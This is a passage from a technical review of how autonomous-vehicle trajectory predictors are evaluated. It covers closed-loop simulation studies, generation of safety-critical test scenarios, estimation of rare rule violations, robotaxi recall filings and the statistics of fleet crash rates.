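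This is much closer to what road safety requires, but it puts no limit on false alarms. If the predictor barely distinguishes red-light runners from other drivers, the threshold will be so low that the ego vehicle brakes for nearly everyone. The method also needs recordings of the rare event. Detecting 99.9% of red-light runners would take at least 999 recorded violations. If five drivers in 1,000 run the light, the developer would have to record about 200,000 cars approaching a red light to collect that many.

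## Simulation tests with learned road users

A simulator can produce a red-light runner whenever a test needs one, so developers don't have to record 200,000 cars to find one. It also lets the ego vehicle act on its forecasts and shows what happens as a result. Developers can use it to check whether a more accurate predictor makes the ego vehicle drive more safely, and to estimate how often the vehicle would crash or break a rule. Both uses depend on how the simulated road users behave.

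### Accurate forecasts and good driving

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu et al., 2023) combined eight predictors with two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense traffic on real road maps. The predictors ranged from one that assumes constant velocity to neural networks that use a map and the positions of other road users. The simpler planner treats the forecast paths as certain and avoids them, while the other weighs many possible futures, including reactions to the ego vehicle. In each experiment, the ego vehicle drove 50 scenarios with each predictor, and a driving score gave equal weight to safety, average speed and comfort. Collisions were rare, so the safety part measured how often the ego vehicle came within 1 m of another road user.

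Average displacement error on recordings from the same simulator did not predict this score. With the more sophisticated planner, less accurate predictors tended to produce better driving, though the trend was not statistically significant. When Tran and colleagues measured the same error while the ego vehicle was driving with each predictor, smaller errors were associated with better driving. They attribute most of the difference to a "dynamics gap". Every predictor is tested on the same traffic in a recording, but during driving each predictor changes what the ego vehicle does and therefore what the vehicles around it do.

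The next table shows how far each change to the accuracy measure moved its correlation with the driving score in the expected direction.

| Change to the accuracy measure | Simpler planner | Planner that weighs many futures |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the error while the ego vehicle drives | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Score the best of several forecasts | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Count only road users who may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
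| Include road users with gaps in their tracks | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Total disparity | 1.00 | 1.65 |

If the total is the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, the coefficient moved from about 0 to −0.77 with the simpler planner and from +0.65 to −0.51 with the other. With only eight predictors, chance can easily produce a coefficient of 0.5, so on this reading the result is convincing for the simpler planner but only suggestive for the other. The improved measure also saves no work, because a developer who has measured the error in the simulator has already seen how well the ego vehicle drives there.

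The predictor's speed and accuracy both affected the planner's score. When the simulator ran in real time, the sophisticated planner scored 0.753 with the constant-velocity predictor and 0.616 with HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 times as long per forecast. With the simulator slowed to a thirtieth of real time, the scores were 0.761 and 0.753, respectively. A benchmark that pauses the simulation for every forecast would not show this effect.

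More recent predictors show a similar pattern. *Closing the Loop* tested three of them, and smaller versions of each, on scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user would reach the same point at nearly the same time. For example, if one is 30 m away at 10 m/s and the other is 20 m away at 8 m/s, they arrive half a second apart. Higher accuracy on recordings did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases the ego vehicle drove as well or better with a smaller version that had up to 86% fewer parameters.

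The two studies disagree about the importance of temporal consistency, which means that successive forecasts of the same scene agree. *Closing the Loop* names it as a critical factor, while Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation with driving performance. This may be because one of the planners in *Closing the Loop* uses only the most probable mode. If the predictor gives "pulls out" 51% and "waits" 49%, then reverses them a tenth of a second later, this planner may start to brake and then stop braking. The same reversal would barely affect a planner that weighs all the modes. *Closing the Loop* also replayed the other road users from recordings, so they could not react to the ego vehicle.

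Displacement error is also a poor guide to the driving performance of networks that plan the ego vehicle's own path. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven such systems and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and the closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from chance. The system with the smallest error had the second-lowest driving score. A newer open-loop score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems. It rates the planned path on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress.

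Progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, and avoiding collisions had one of 0.45. This does not mean that progress matters more for safety. The eight systems differed little on collisions, since all of them avoided at-fault collisions in 97.8 to 99.5% of the open-loop scenes, and the closed-loop score deducts 30% each time the vehicle drives too slowly. The system with the best collision result came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A safety case therefore needs the collision rate reported separately. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) does this for each half second of a six-second run.

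### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A planning-aware metric gives more weight to forecast errors that would change what the ego vehicle does. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, wanted one that does not depend on a particular planner. They fitted a cost function to recorded human driving, with terms for staying in the lane, driving smoothly and keeping away from others. The gradient of this cost shows how sensitive the plan is to each forecast position. The metric is then

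planning-aware error = average over road users of (1 + extra weight) × displacement error

In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts of the other vehicle's path each had an average displacement error of 0.075. The forecast that veered into the ego vehicle's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, and the one that steered away had a sensitivity of 0.21. The true path had a sensitivity of 0.57. In this example, a forecast's extra weight is the amount by which its sensitivity exceeds that of the true path, or zero if it doesn't. The first forecast therefore gets an extra weight of 0.33, which raises its weighted error to 0.10, while the second forecast's error stays at 0.075.

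This version penalises the wrong mistake for safety. The first forecast would cause unnecessary avoidance, while the second leaves the ego vehicle unprepared for a vehicle nearer its path than forecast. Using the absolute difference would give the two forecasts similar weights, 0.33 and 0.36. Ivanovic and Pavone leave the choice of weighting open, so a developer could also weight missed threats more heavily than false alarms.

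They applied the idea to Trajectron++ on the nuScenes recordings and found that its most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles with the greatest influence on the plan. They did not test whether the metric predicts closed-loop driving better than displacement error. The study by Tran and colleagues provides an indirect test. Counting only road users who may affect the plan improved the correlation by 0.17 and 0.20, which is useful but much less than the improvement from letting the ego vehicle drive.

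### Overconfident anticipation

Some predictors take the ego vehicle's planned path as an input, so that the planner can ask how others would respond to it. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, warn that such a predictor can become overconfident that others will yield. Suppose a developer trains it on 100 recordings in which a human driver approaches a side road where another car is waiting:

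| | Approaching driver kept going | Approaching driver braked |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting car yielded | 76 | 4 |
| Waiting car pulled out | 4 | 16 |

The waiting car yielded in 76 of the 80 recordings in which the approaching driver kept going, so the predictor learns that 95% of cars yield to a driver who keeps going. But many of these drivers kept going because they saw the other car yielding, and the 16 who braked did so because the waiting car pulled out. If the ego vehicle keeps going regardless, and waiting drivers pay no attention to it, only 80% will yield, so the risk of a conflict is 20%, four times the planner's estimate. Some drivers would react, so the true risk could be lower, but these recordings don't show by how much.

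Tang and colleagues propose treating the ego vehicle's plan as an intervention. The forecast of another driver's motion at a given moment may then depend on what the ego vehicle has done up to that moment, but not on what it will do later, because the other driver cannot see the future. Their test for this property uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it, to measure how much the ego vehicle's later motion influences earlier parts of the forecast.

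A simulation with replayed traffic would hide the problem, because every car that yielded in the recording would yield again, whatever the ego vehicle did.

### How realistic the simulated drivers are

In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali and colleagues introduced, each entry simulates every test scene 32 times. The scoring software measures quantities such as speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and departures from the road. It makes a histogram of the 32 values of each quantity and uses it to estimate the probability of the value in the recording. If 24 of the 32 simulations put a car in the same speed range as the recording, the probability is about 0.75. The realism score, between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of these probabilities, with extra weight on collisions and road departures.

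The top published scores have converged. In 2025, *TrajTok* reported 0.7852 and *SMART-R1* reported 0.7858. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because it must spread its probability over everything the driver might have done.

An average of this kind can favour a model that leaves out rare violations. Suppose the score had a component for running red lights, and drivers ran the light in 5 of 1,000 test scenes that look alike beforehand. A model whose drivers never run the light assigns probability 1 to the observed outcome in 995 scenes and 0 in the other five, for an average of 0.995. A model whose drivers run it at the observed rate assigns 0.995 in 995 scenes and 0.005 in the other five, for an average of 0.990. A developer who chose the model with the higher score would therefore test the ego vehicle in simulations where no other driver runs a red light.

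The recordings also show what other drivers did around an ego vehicle that drove in one particular way. A new planner may brake earlier or leave smaller gaps, and the realism score does not measure whether the simulated drivers react to these differences as people would.

### Steering a diffusion model with STL

If a behaviour model rarely produces a dangerous manoeuvre, a tester can steer the model towards one. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) introduced Controllable Traffic Generation (CTG), which lets the tester specify the manoeuvre as an STL formula. CTG uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise added to recorded driving. It generates traffic by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps until realistic paths remain. At each step, CTG also shifts the unfinished paths in the direction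 that raises the formula's robustness value.

Suppose the formula requires a car's speed to always stay below 10 m/s, and the unfinished path has speeds of 9, 11 and 12 m/s. The robustness value is −2 m/s, and following its gradient lowers the third speed. The next cleaning step may raise that speed again if most recorded cars drove faster there. The finished path is a compromise between the formula and ordinary traffic, so the tester still has to check whether the path satisfies the formula.

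A dangerous scene also needs different requirements for different road users. A tester might want one car to cut in closely and the ego vehicle to respond safely. If a single objective contains both requirements, the ego vehicle's safety term can push the other car away and cancel the cut-in. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, solve this by giving each clause of the formula an owner, the only road user whose path that clause may change. For a lead vehicle that brakes hard, the method works as follows:

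1. Take a scene from a diffusion model or planner as a starting point.
2. Change the lead vehicle's path until it brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second and the ego vehicle would hit it by driving on as before.
3. Find the moment at which the braking becomes observable, defined as more than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds.
4. Starting 0.6 seconds later, change the ego vehicle's path by as little as possible until it stays behind the lead vehicle, in its lane and clear of others.
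5. Check every clause and reject the scene if one fails.

The ego vehicle follows its original path until its response begins in step 4, so it cannot react before there is anything to see. When Zeng and colleagues ran CTG++, a successor of CTG that controls all vehicles jointly, the ego vehicle reacted too early in all 500 outputs.

#### Results for cut-ins and braking

Separate checking programs judged 400 attempts to generate a scene with a cut-in or a braking lead vehicle. A scene was valid only if it contained a real threat and the ego vehicle avoided it.

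| Version | Valid scenes |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71% |
| Both vehicles solved together | 66% |
| Hand-written objective with tuned weights | 57% |
| Each clause may move every vehicle it mentions | 1% |

Ownership accounts for most of the result. Solving both vehicles together lowers it by only five percentage points, but also changes the kind of scene. In 41% of the resulting cut-ins, the other car hit the ego vehicle's original path, although the formula required an unsafe gap without a collision. The formula's own check was strict but reliable, since 203 of the 204 scenes it accepted also passed the separate judges. The same team wrote those judges, so they may be based on the same assumptions about what counts as a threat.

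The method is much weaker at junctions. It produced valid turning scenes in 13% of attempts on nuScenes and at most 2% on CommonRoad, another scene collection. A language model can draft the formulas from a description. With these drafts, the method produced at least one valid scene for 11 of the 16 pre-crash types that the data could represent. For four of the 11, only one attempt succeeded.

Zeng and colleagues then tested two learned planners in the generated scenes. On nuScenes, Diffusion Planner failed in 6% of them and Flow Planner in 17%, compared with 0% and 2% in the same scenes before the change. These failures reveal real weaknesses in the planners, since braking in lane after the delay, at no more than 2 m/s², avoided the collision in all 284 valid cut-in and braking scenes from the main comparison.

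The failure rates depend on how hard the tester makes the scenes. One constant in the formula sets how much braking the ego vehicle must already need when it is first allowed to respond. Setting this constant to 4 m/s² raised Flow Planner's failure rate in CommonRoad braking scenes from 14% to 57%, and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%. Failure rates in generated scenes can therefore be used to compare planners on the same test, but not to estimate crashes per kilometre unless it is known how often such scenes occur.

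The scenes also helped with training. After additional training on ordinary driving alone, Diffusion Planner had a failure rate of 36.8% in a set of critical test scenes. Adding the generated scenes lowered the rate to 34.0%, or to 26.7% when the formula also required the ego vehicle to keep a 1.5-second gap after the threat appeared. Scenes from the hand-written objective with the same target gap lowered it to 21.7%. The following distance in the training examples mattered more than the method that generated them. Both sets of scenes with the 1.5-second gap also made the planner slower in harmless scenes, reducing its progress by about four percentage points.

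### Estimating rare violations

To estimate how often the ego vehicle breaks a rule, the simplest approach is to run many random simulations and count. If a violation occurs once in 500 runs, 100 runs will probably contain none. Adaptive splitting saves runs by copying the ones that come closest to a violation and continuing them with new random events. The robustness value shows how close each run came. Suppose the rule requires a gap of at least 5 m, and the tester keeps the 20 most dangerous of 100 runs at each stage:

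| Stage | Margin below which the 20 runs fall | Estimated probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 m | 20% |
| 2 | 3 m | 20% × 20% = 4% |
| 3 | 1 m | 4% × 20% = 0.8% |

After each stage, the tester replaces the other 80 runs with copies of the 20. Each copy follows its original until the margin first falls below the threshold, and the simulator then generates a new continuation. If 25 of the 100 runs break the rule after the third stage, the estimate is 20% × 20% × 20% × 25% = 0.2%. This takes 100 full runs and 240 partial ones. On average, 340 ordinary runs would contain fewer than one violation.

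In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) applied the method to a four-second lane change on a motorway. A statistical model of a laser-based detector produced random errors, such as missing or misplacing a vehicle. They started with 250 runs, replaced the safest 25 at each stage, and estimated violations of four rules from the set that Maierhofer and colleagues formalised.

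| Rule | 100,000 ordinary runs | 250 ordinary runs | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.88% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 0.36% | 0% | 0.47% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0% | 0.15% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.0048% | 0% | 0.035% |

Splitting came close for the first three rules. For the rarest, its estimate was seven times too high, and the results varied widely between repetitions. The reference value is also uncertain there, because 0.0048% of 100,000 runs is only about five violations. The comparison with 250 ordinary runs also favours splitting, because it leaves out the runs added at each stage. Splitting replaces a tenth of the runs at a time, so it needs about 45 stages to reach 0.88%, which adds more than 1,000 partial runs. It did much better than importance sampling, which makes detector errors more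 common and then corrects for this when calculating the probability. A version of importance sampling that learned which errors to exaggerate underestimated the probability of safe-distance violations by a factor of more than 1,000.

All the randomness in this experiment came from the detector. The other vehicles started in the same places and followed the same pattern in every run. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that their method would also work with random traffic behaviour, but the estimate would then depend on how well the simulator represents that behaviour.

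### What a simulated failure rate supports

Suppose real drivers run a particular red light five times in 1,000 approaches, while the behaviour model does so once in 10,000. If the ego vehicle is equally likely to avoid a red-light runner in simulation and on the road, the simulated rate of these collisions will be 50 times too low. Adaptive splitting would estimate this wrong rate efficiently, and more runs would narrow the error bars without correcting the bias.

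A simulated failure rate is still good evidence about faults when the simulated drivers are unverified. If the ego vehicle hits a car it could have avoided by braking gently, the developer should fix the planner, however rare the situation is. The rate can also show that a software update has made the ego vehicle worse in scenes it used to handle. The rate is weaker evidence that one planner is safer than another, because the ranking may depend on the drivers. An assertive planner may look safe among simulated drivers who always yield, and a cautious one may look bad in replayed traffic because the car behind never slows down for it.

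To support a claim about crashes on the road, the developer would have to compare simulated drivers with real ones on the behaviour that causes crashes. The developer would first compare their violation rates in each kind of situation, counting only drivers to whom the rule applied. Measuring a rate of five in 1,000 to within 10% takes about 380 violations, or 77,000 recorded approaches. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to the same precision takes nearly four million approaches. The developer would also have to compare how the violations happen, since a driver who rolls through a red light at walking pace is much easier to avoid than one who crosses at 50 km/h.

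Reactions to the ego vehicle are harder to validate from recordings, for the same reason that predictors become overconfident. A fleet could instead vary its driving at random within safe limits and record how others react. For example, if the simulator predicts that 4% of waiting cars pull out when the ego vehicle approaches at 50 km/h and 10% when it approaches at 30 km/h, about 280 approaches at each speed would usually be enough to detect the difference. This is a small experiment for a company with vehicles on the road. However, it would test typical drivers, since the rare driver who doesn't look at all would hardly appear in 560 approaches.

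The developer could also test the simulator as a whole by publishing its forecast for a new city before the vehicles start driving there. Collisions would be too rare to check the forecast quickly, so it would have to include more frequent events, such as hard braking and gaps shorter than the safe distance. A simulator that predicted these events accurately could still be wrong about collisions if the worst drivers behave differently from merely careless ones.

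## Recalls and road data

Recall filings describe some unusual drivers that simulators tend to leave out. A company that finds a safety defect in vehicles on US roads must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, even if the company owns every vehicle and has already updated the software. In four of these reports, the company links a collision to a wrong forecast of another vehicle's motion. None explains in detail how the predictor reached its forecast, so classifying the failures takes some inference.

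### A driver who ignored a turn lane

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) for recall 22E-072 describes a June 2022 crash involving a driverless Cruise taxi that was turning left across oncoming traffic. A car was approaching at about 40 mph, above the 25 mph limit, in a lane for buses and right turns. The taxi predicted that the car would turn right into its path and braked hard in the junction to avoid a frontal collision. The car instead left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the taxi.

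The forecast assumed that the driver would obey the lane marking, although the driver was already driving far above the speed limit. Cruise defends the assumption as reasonable, and the police report named the other driver as the party most at fault. As in the RSS examples, the crash happened even though the automated vehicle was not considered to blame.

The car's speed was also evidence against a right turn. On a corner with a radius of 10 m, 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s², roughly four times what tyres can provide on dry asphalt. The driver would have had to slow to about 20 mph before turning, which takes at least 15 m of full braking. Applying this physical limit would have removed the right-turn mode once the car was too close to the corner to slow down in time. Cruise does not report the distances, so the mode might have been removed too late to help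 a taxi that was already in the junction.

Reachable sets with legal limits could have failed in the same way. After observing the violation, the software would have stopped assuming that this driver obeyed the speed limit, but it would have kept assuming that the driver would follow the turn-lane rule until the car left the lane. Assuming that a driver in a turn lane may also go straight would have covered this case. That assumption would have restricted the taxi little here, because both possible paths conflicted with its turn and so it would have had reason to wait either way.

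Cruise first disabled unprotected left turns and reduced the area where its taxis operated. It then installed an update that improved predictions in similar conditions, and concluded that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

### Forecasts of violations that did not happen

The collision described in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) closely resembles the example of the car waiting in a side road. A car crept out of a driveway towards an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi's lane in Las Vegas, then stopped. The robotaxi made what Zoox calls an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. It planned its path accordingly and could not avoid a collision, which injured nobody. Zoox does not describe the planned path, but a vehicle that predicts another will keep moving might steer to pass behind it.

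A driver leaving a driveway normally has to yield to traffic on the road. On that reading, the Zoox predictor forecast a violation but the driver complied, so adding a right-of-way rule to the predictor would have improved its forecast. The Cruise predictor forecast that a driver would follow a turn-lane rule that the driver then broke, so adding that rule would have made its forecast worse. Giving traffic rules more or less weight could not have corrected both forecasts.

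Zoox's wording suggests that the main fault was the predictor's overconfidence. If the predictor had given "proceeds" 60% and "stops" 40%, the planner might have slowed down. A reachable set would have included the stop without any probabilities, because a creeping car can halt within centimetres. To stay clear of the whole set, the robotaxi would have had to slow down until it could stop before reaching the car. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², stopping takes about 29 m from 40 mph and 13 m from 25 mph. This may be why Zoox found the problem only above 40 mph.

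Wrongly predicting danger can also cause a collision. In April 2024, motorcycles hit the back of two Zoox test vehicles that had braked unnecessarily hard, according to Zoox's chronology of an earlier recall. One vehicle had braked for a cyclist beside it. The other had wrongly predicted a collision when a motorcycle approached quickly between the lanes and moved across behind it. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither fault was a defect, but in March 2025 it decided to recall the software, which it had already updated.

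If a violation forecast enlarges a reachable set, a false alarm can make the vehicle brake hard, which causes a short delay and also puts the road users behind it at risk.

### A hidden bus section and a towed pickup

In March 2023, an articulated bus pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car at first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus.

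The two sections of an articulated bus are joined, so they must travel at nearly the same speed when the bus drives straight. The software appears to have inferred the motion of the visible rear section from the assumed motion of the hidden front section. It should have done the reverse, because the slowing rear section was evidence that the front was slowing too.

A safe-distance rule would not have depended on this inference, because it allows for hard braking by whatever is directly ahead, which here was the bus's rear section. The bus had just pulled out, so the gap may have been too short from the start, but the rule would then have required the car to brake immediately.

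Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with the same towed pickup. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards along the centre turn lane, at a persistent angle that left it sticking out into the adjacent lane. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

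Waymo does not say what its software predicted. The software likely relied on the pickup's heading, since a car with all its wheels on the road usually moves in the direction it points. A hard constraint based on the same vehicle model would have removed the correct forecast, even though the constraint encodes physics rather than law. A reachable set based only on an acceleration limit would probably have contained the pickup, because it starts from the measured velocity and does not use the heading.

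### Recalls for other faults

The recalls that followed the Zoox driveway case mostly concern other parts of driving. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 vehicles that could cross lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles whose software might not detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes, which is a perception fault. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo systems that could drive into standing water. A month later it acknowledged another recall, of 3,871 systems that could enter closed construction zones on freeways.

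In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls of 4,488 vehicles each, apparently its whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns vehicles that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. A formal specification could state a requirement for either case, but that requirement would constrain the ego vehicle's own driving. Correctly predicting every other road user would not prevent these faults.

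The filings' shift away from prediction is weak evidence that predictors have improved, because companies describe how the vehicle behaved, and one description can cover faults in several components. Emergency scenes, for instance, involve unusual road users as well as smoke and hand signals. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, reports that NHTSA has told companies to handle such scenes better and not to treat them as rare edge cases.

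One open investigation may involve prediction. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, had run out from behind a parked SUV. If the sensors could not detect the child in time, the relevant formal assumption would be about hidden pedestrians and how fast they may emerge.

A software update does not always fix the problem. Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 because its robotaxis were driving past stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions, and says that the company had updated all affected vehicles by 17 November. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents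 had happened after the update.

The problem with closed freeway lanes also returned after the June 2026 recall. Waymo vehicles had 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers. Waymo then stopped using freeways.

### How much driving would confirm a fix

The four prediction faults had quick fixes. Each recall covered every vehicle that ran the affected software, since every copy had the same fault.

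| Case | Vehicles | Collision | Update installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding car in a turn lane (Cruise) | 80 | 3 June 2022 | 6 July 2022 |
| Articulated bus (Cruise) | 300 | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 |
| Towed pickup (Waymo) | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| Creeping car (Zoox) | 270 | 8 April 2025 | 16 to 17 April 2025 |

Road driving could not have confirmed these fixes so soon, because of the rule of three. If an event happens independently at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. If a fleet has driven N miles without the event, the rate is therefore below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result.

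The same rule works for any count of opportunities, such as left turns. Cruise had recorded one such collision in 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. To show with 95% confidence that the new software's rate was below one in 123,560, Cruise would have needed about 371,000 such turns without a repeat. The old rate was also uncertain, since one event in 123,560 turns is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 22,000 to one in 4.9 million.

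Cruise and Zoox relied on other evidence. Cruise concluded that the updated software would have avoided the collision, and Zoox tested its update in simulation and on vehicles with safety drivers. This approach is reasonable for a known fault, because the developer can recreate the scene and vary the speeds and distances. It provides less evidence about similar scenes that nobody has thought of, or about new faults the update may have introduced.

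The rule also assumes that events are independent. The two robotaxis that hit the towed pickup ran the same software and encountered the same obstacle, so the second collision was almost a repeat of the first. When events cluster like this, a long clean record may just mean that the fleet has not yet encountered a situation its software mishandles.

### Fleet crash rates

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas, according to Waymo's safety data page. The comparison uses police crash records and mileage from the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. It includes crashes regardless of fault but leaves out freeways.

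The page's text gives rates and percentages, which imply approximate crash counts. The intervals in the next table are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its rates. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
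| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark. For example, the injury benchmark allows for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would be roughly 75%, which is outside the interval but still substantial. Waymo also adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

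Earlier results were similar. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles and found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, and the 95% interval for the 68% reduction is roughly 60 to 76%. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

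Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million miles that partly addresses this objection. In that study, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference, although their drivers can still be drunk or tired.

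#### Cities with no serious crashes

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and reports a 100% reduction in each city. The rule of three gives quite different upper bounds on the number of these crashes per million miles in the three cities.

| City | Miles driven | Human benchmark | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.045 |
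| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record supports a reduction of at least 70%. In Austin the bound is only slightly below the benchmark, and in Atlanta the true rate could be higher than that of human drivers. (The rule of three gives a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval replaces the 3 with 3.7, which would put Austin's bound just above the benchmark too.)

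Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatal accident in 30 billion miles. A fleet would have to drive 90 billion miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it had reached that target. Clubic reports that Waymo added 50 million miles to its record between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, 90 billion miles would take 450 years.

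### Separating the predictor from the rest of the vehicle

A crash rate measures the combined performance of perception, prediction, planning and braking, along with the reactions of everyone else on the road. Suppose one vehicle's predictor makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 encounters, and its planner recovers from 99% of these errors. Another vehicle's predictor makes one in every 10,000 encounters, and its planner recovers from 90%. Both vehicles crash once in 100,000 encounters, although the first predictor makes ten times as many dangerous errors. Combining the first vehicle's predictor with the second vehicle's planner would result in ten times as many crashes.

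Crash types provide some indirect evidence about predictor quality. In Waymo's data, there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the expected 404. A planner depends heavily on forecasts at junctions, so this result would be unlikely with a very bad predictor. But a vehicle that keeps to the speed limit, monitors the road constantly and waits for large gaps might achieve much of the reduction with a mediocre predictor.

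Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. These totals do not show how often the robotaxi was in front, or whether it had braked for a danger that did not exist. An overcautious predictor could cause such crashes by making the vehicle brake unnecessarily, as with the Zoox motorcycle crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it doesn't measure how often they crash. A larger share of one crash type could easily be mistaken for a higher rate. For example, front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those expected for human drivers, but Waymo had about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as expected for human drivers.

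Crash rates also omit failures that caused no crash. The 12 school-bus citations involved no collision, and the closed-lane incidents happened on freeways, which the comparison excludes. According to Infobae, Koopman warned that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases.

To evaluate the predictor separately from the planner, a company would have to compare its logged forecasts with what other road users then did, and count dangerous prediction errors even when the planner recovered from them. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because public crash data contain only outcomes.

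### New software and new cities

Waymo's comparison combines all its driverless miles in these areas across many software releases. The company says that splitting them by release would leave too little data for each one. Combining them is a sensible way to estimate the service's effect on road safety so far, but a new release can behave differently from earlier ones.

Cruise, for example, traced the fault behind the articulated bus collision to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks earlier. Any number of safe miles before that release would have been irrelevant to the fault, because the faulty code did not yet exist.

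A serious decline in safety could also go unnoticed for some time. Suppose a new release raised the rate of serious-injury crashes to about 0.11 per million miles, ten times the rate in Waymo's record so far. It would still have a 58% chance of completing its first five million miles without such a crash. The combined rate would still look excellent because those miles are less than 2% of the total.

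Moving to a new city raises a similar problem even if the software stays the same. The human rate of serious crashes in Waymo's comparison is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. None of the five areas has much snow, so the record contains little evidence about how well the software predicts the path of a car sliding towards a junction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* treats the move as an insurance problem, in which the insurer must decide how much weight to give an existing record in a new area.

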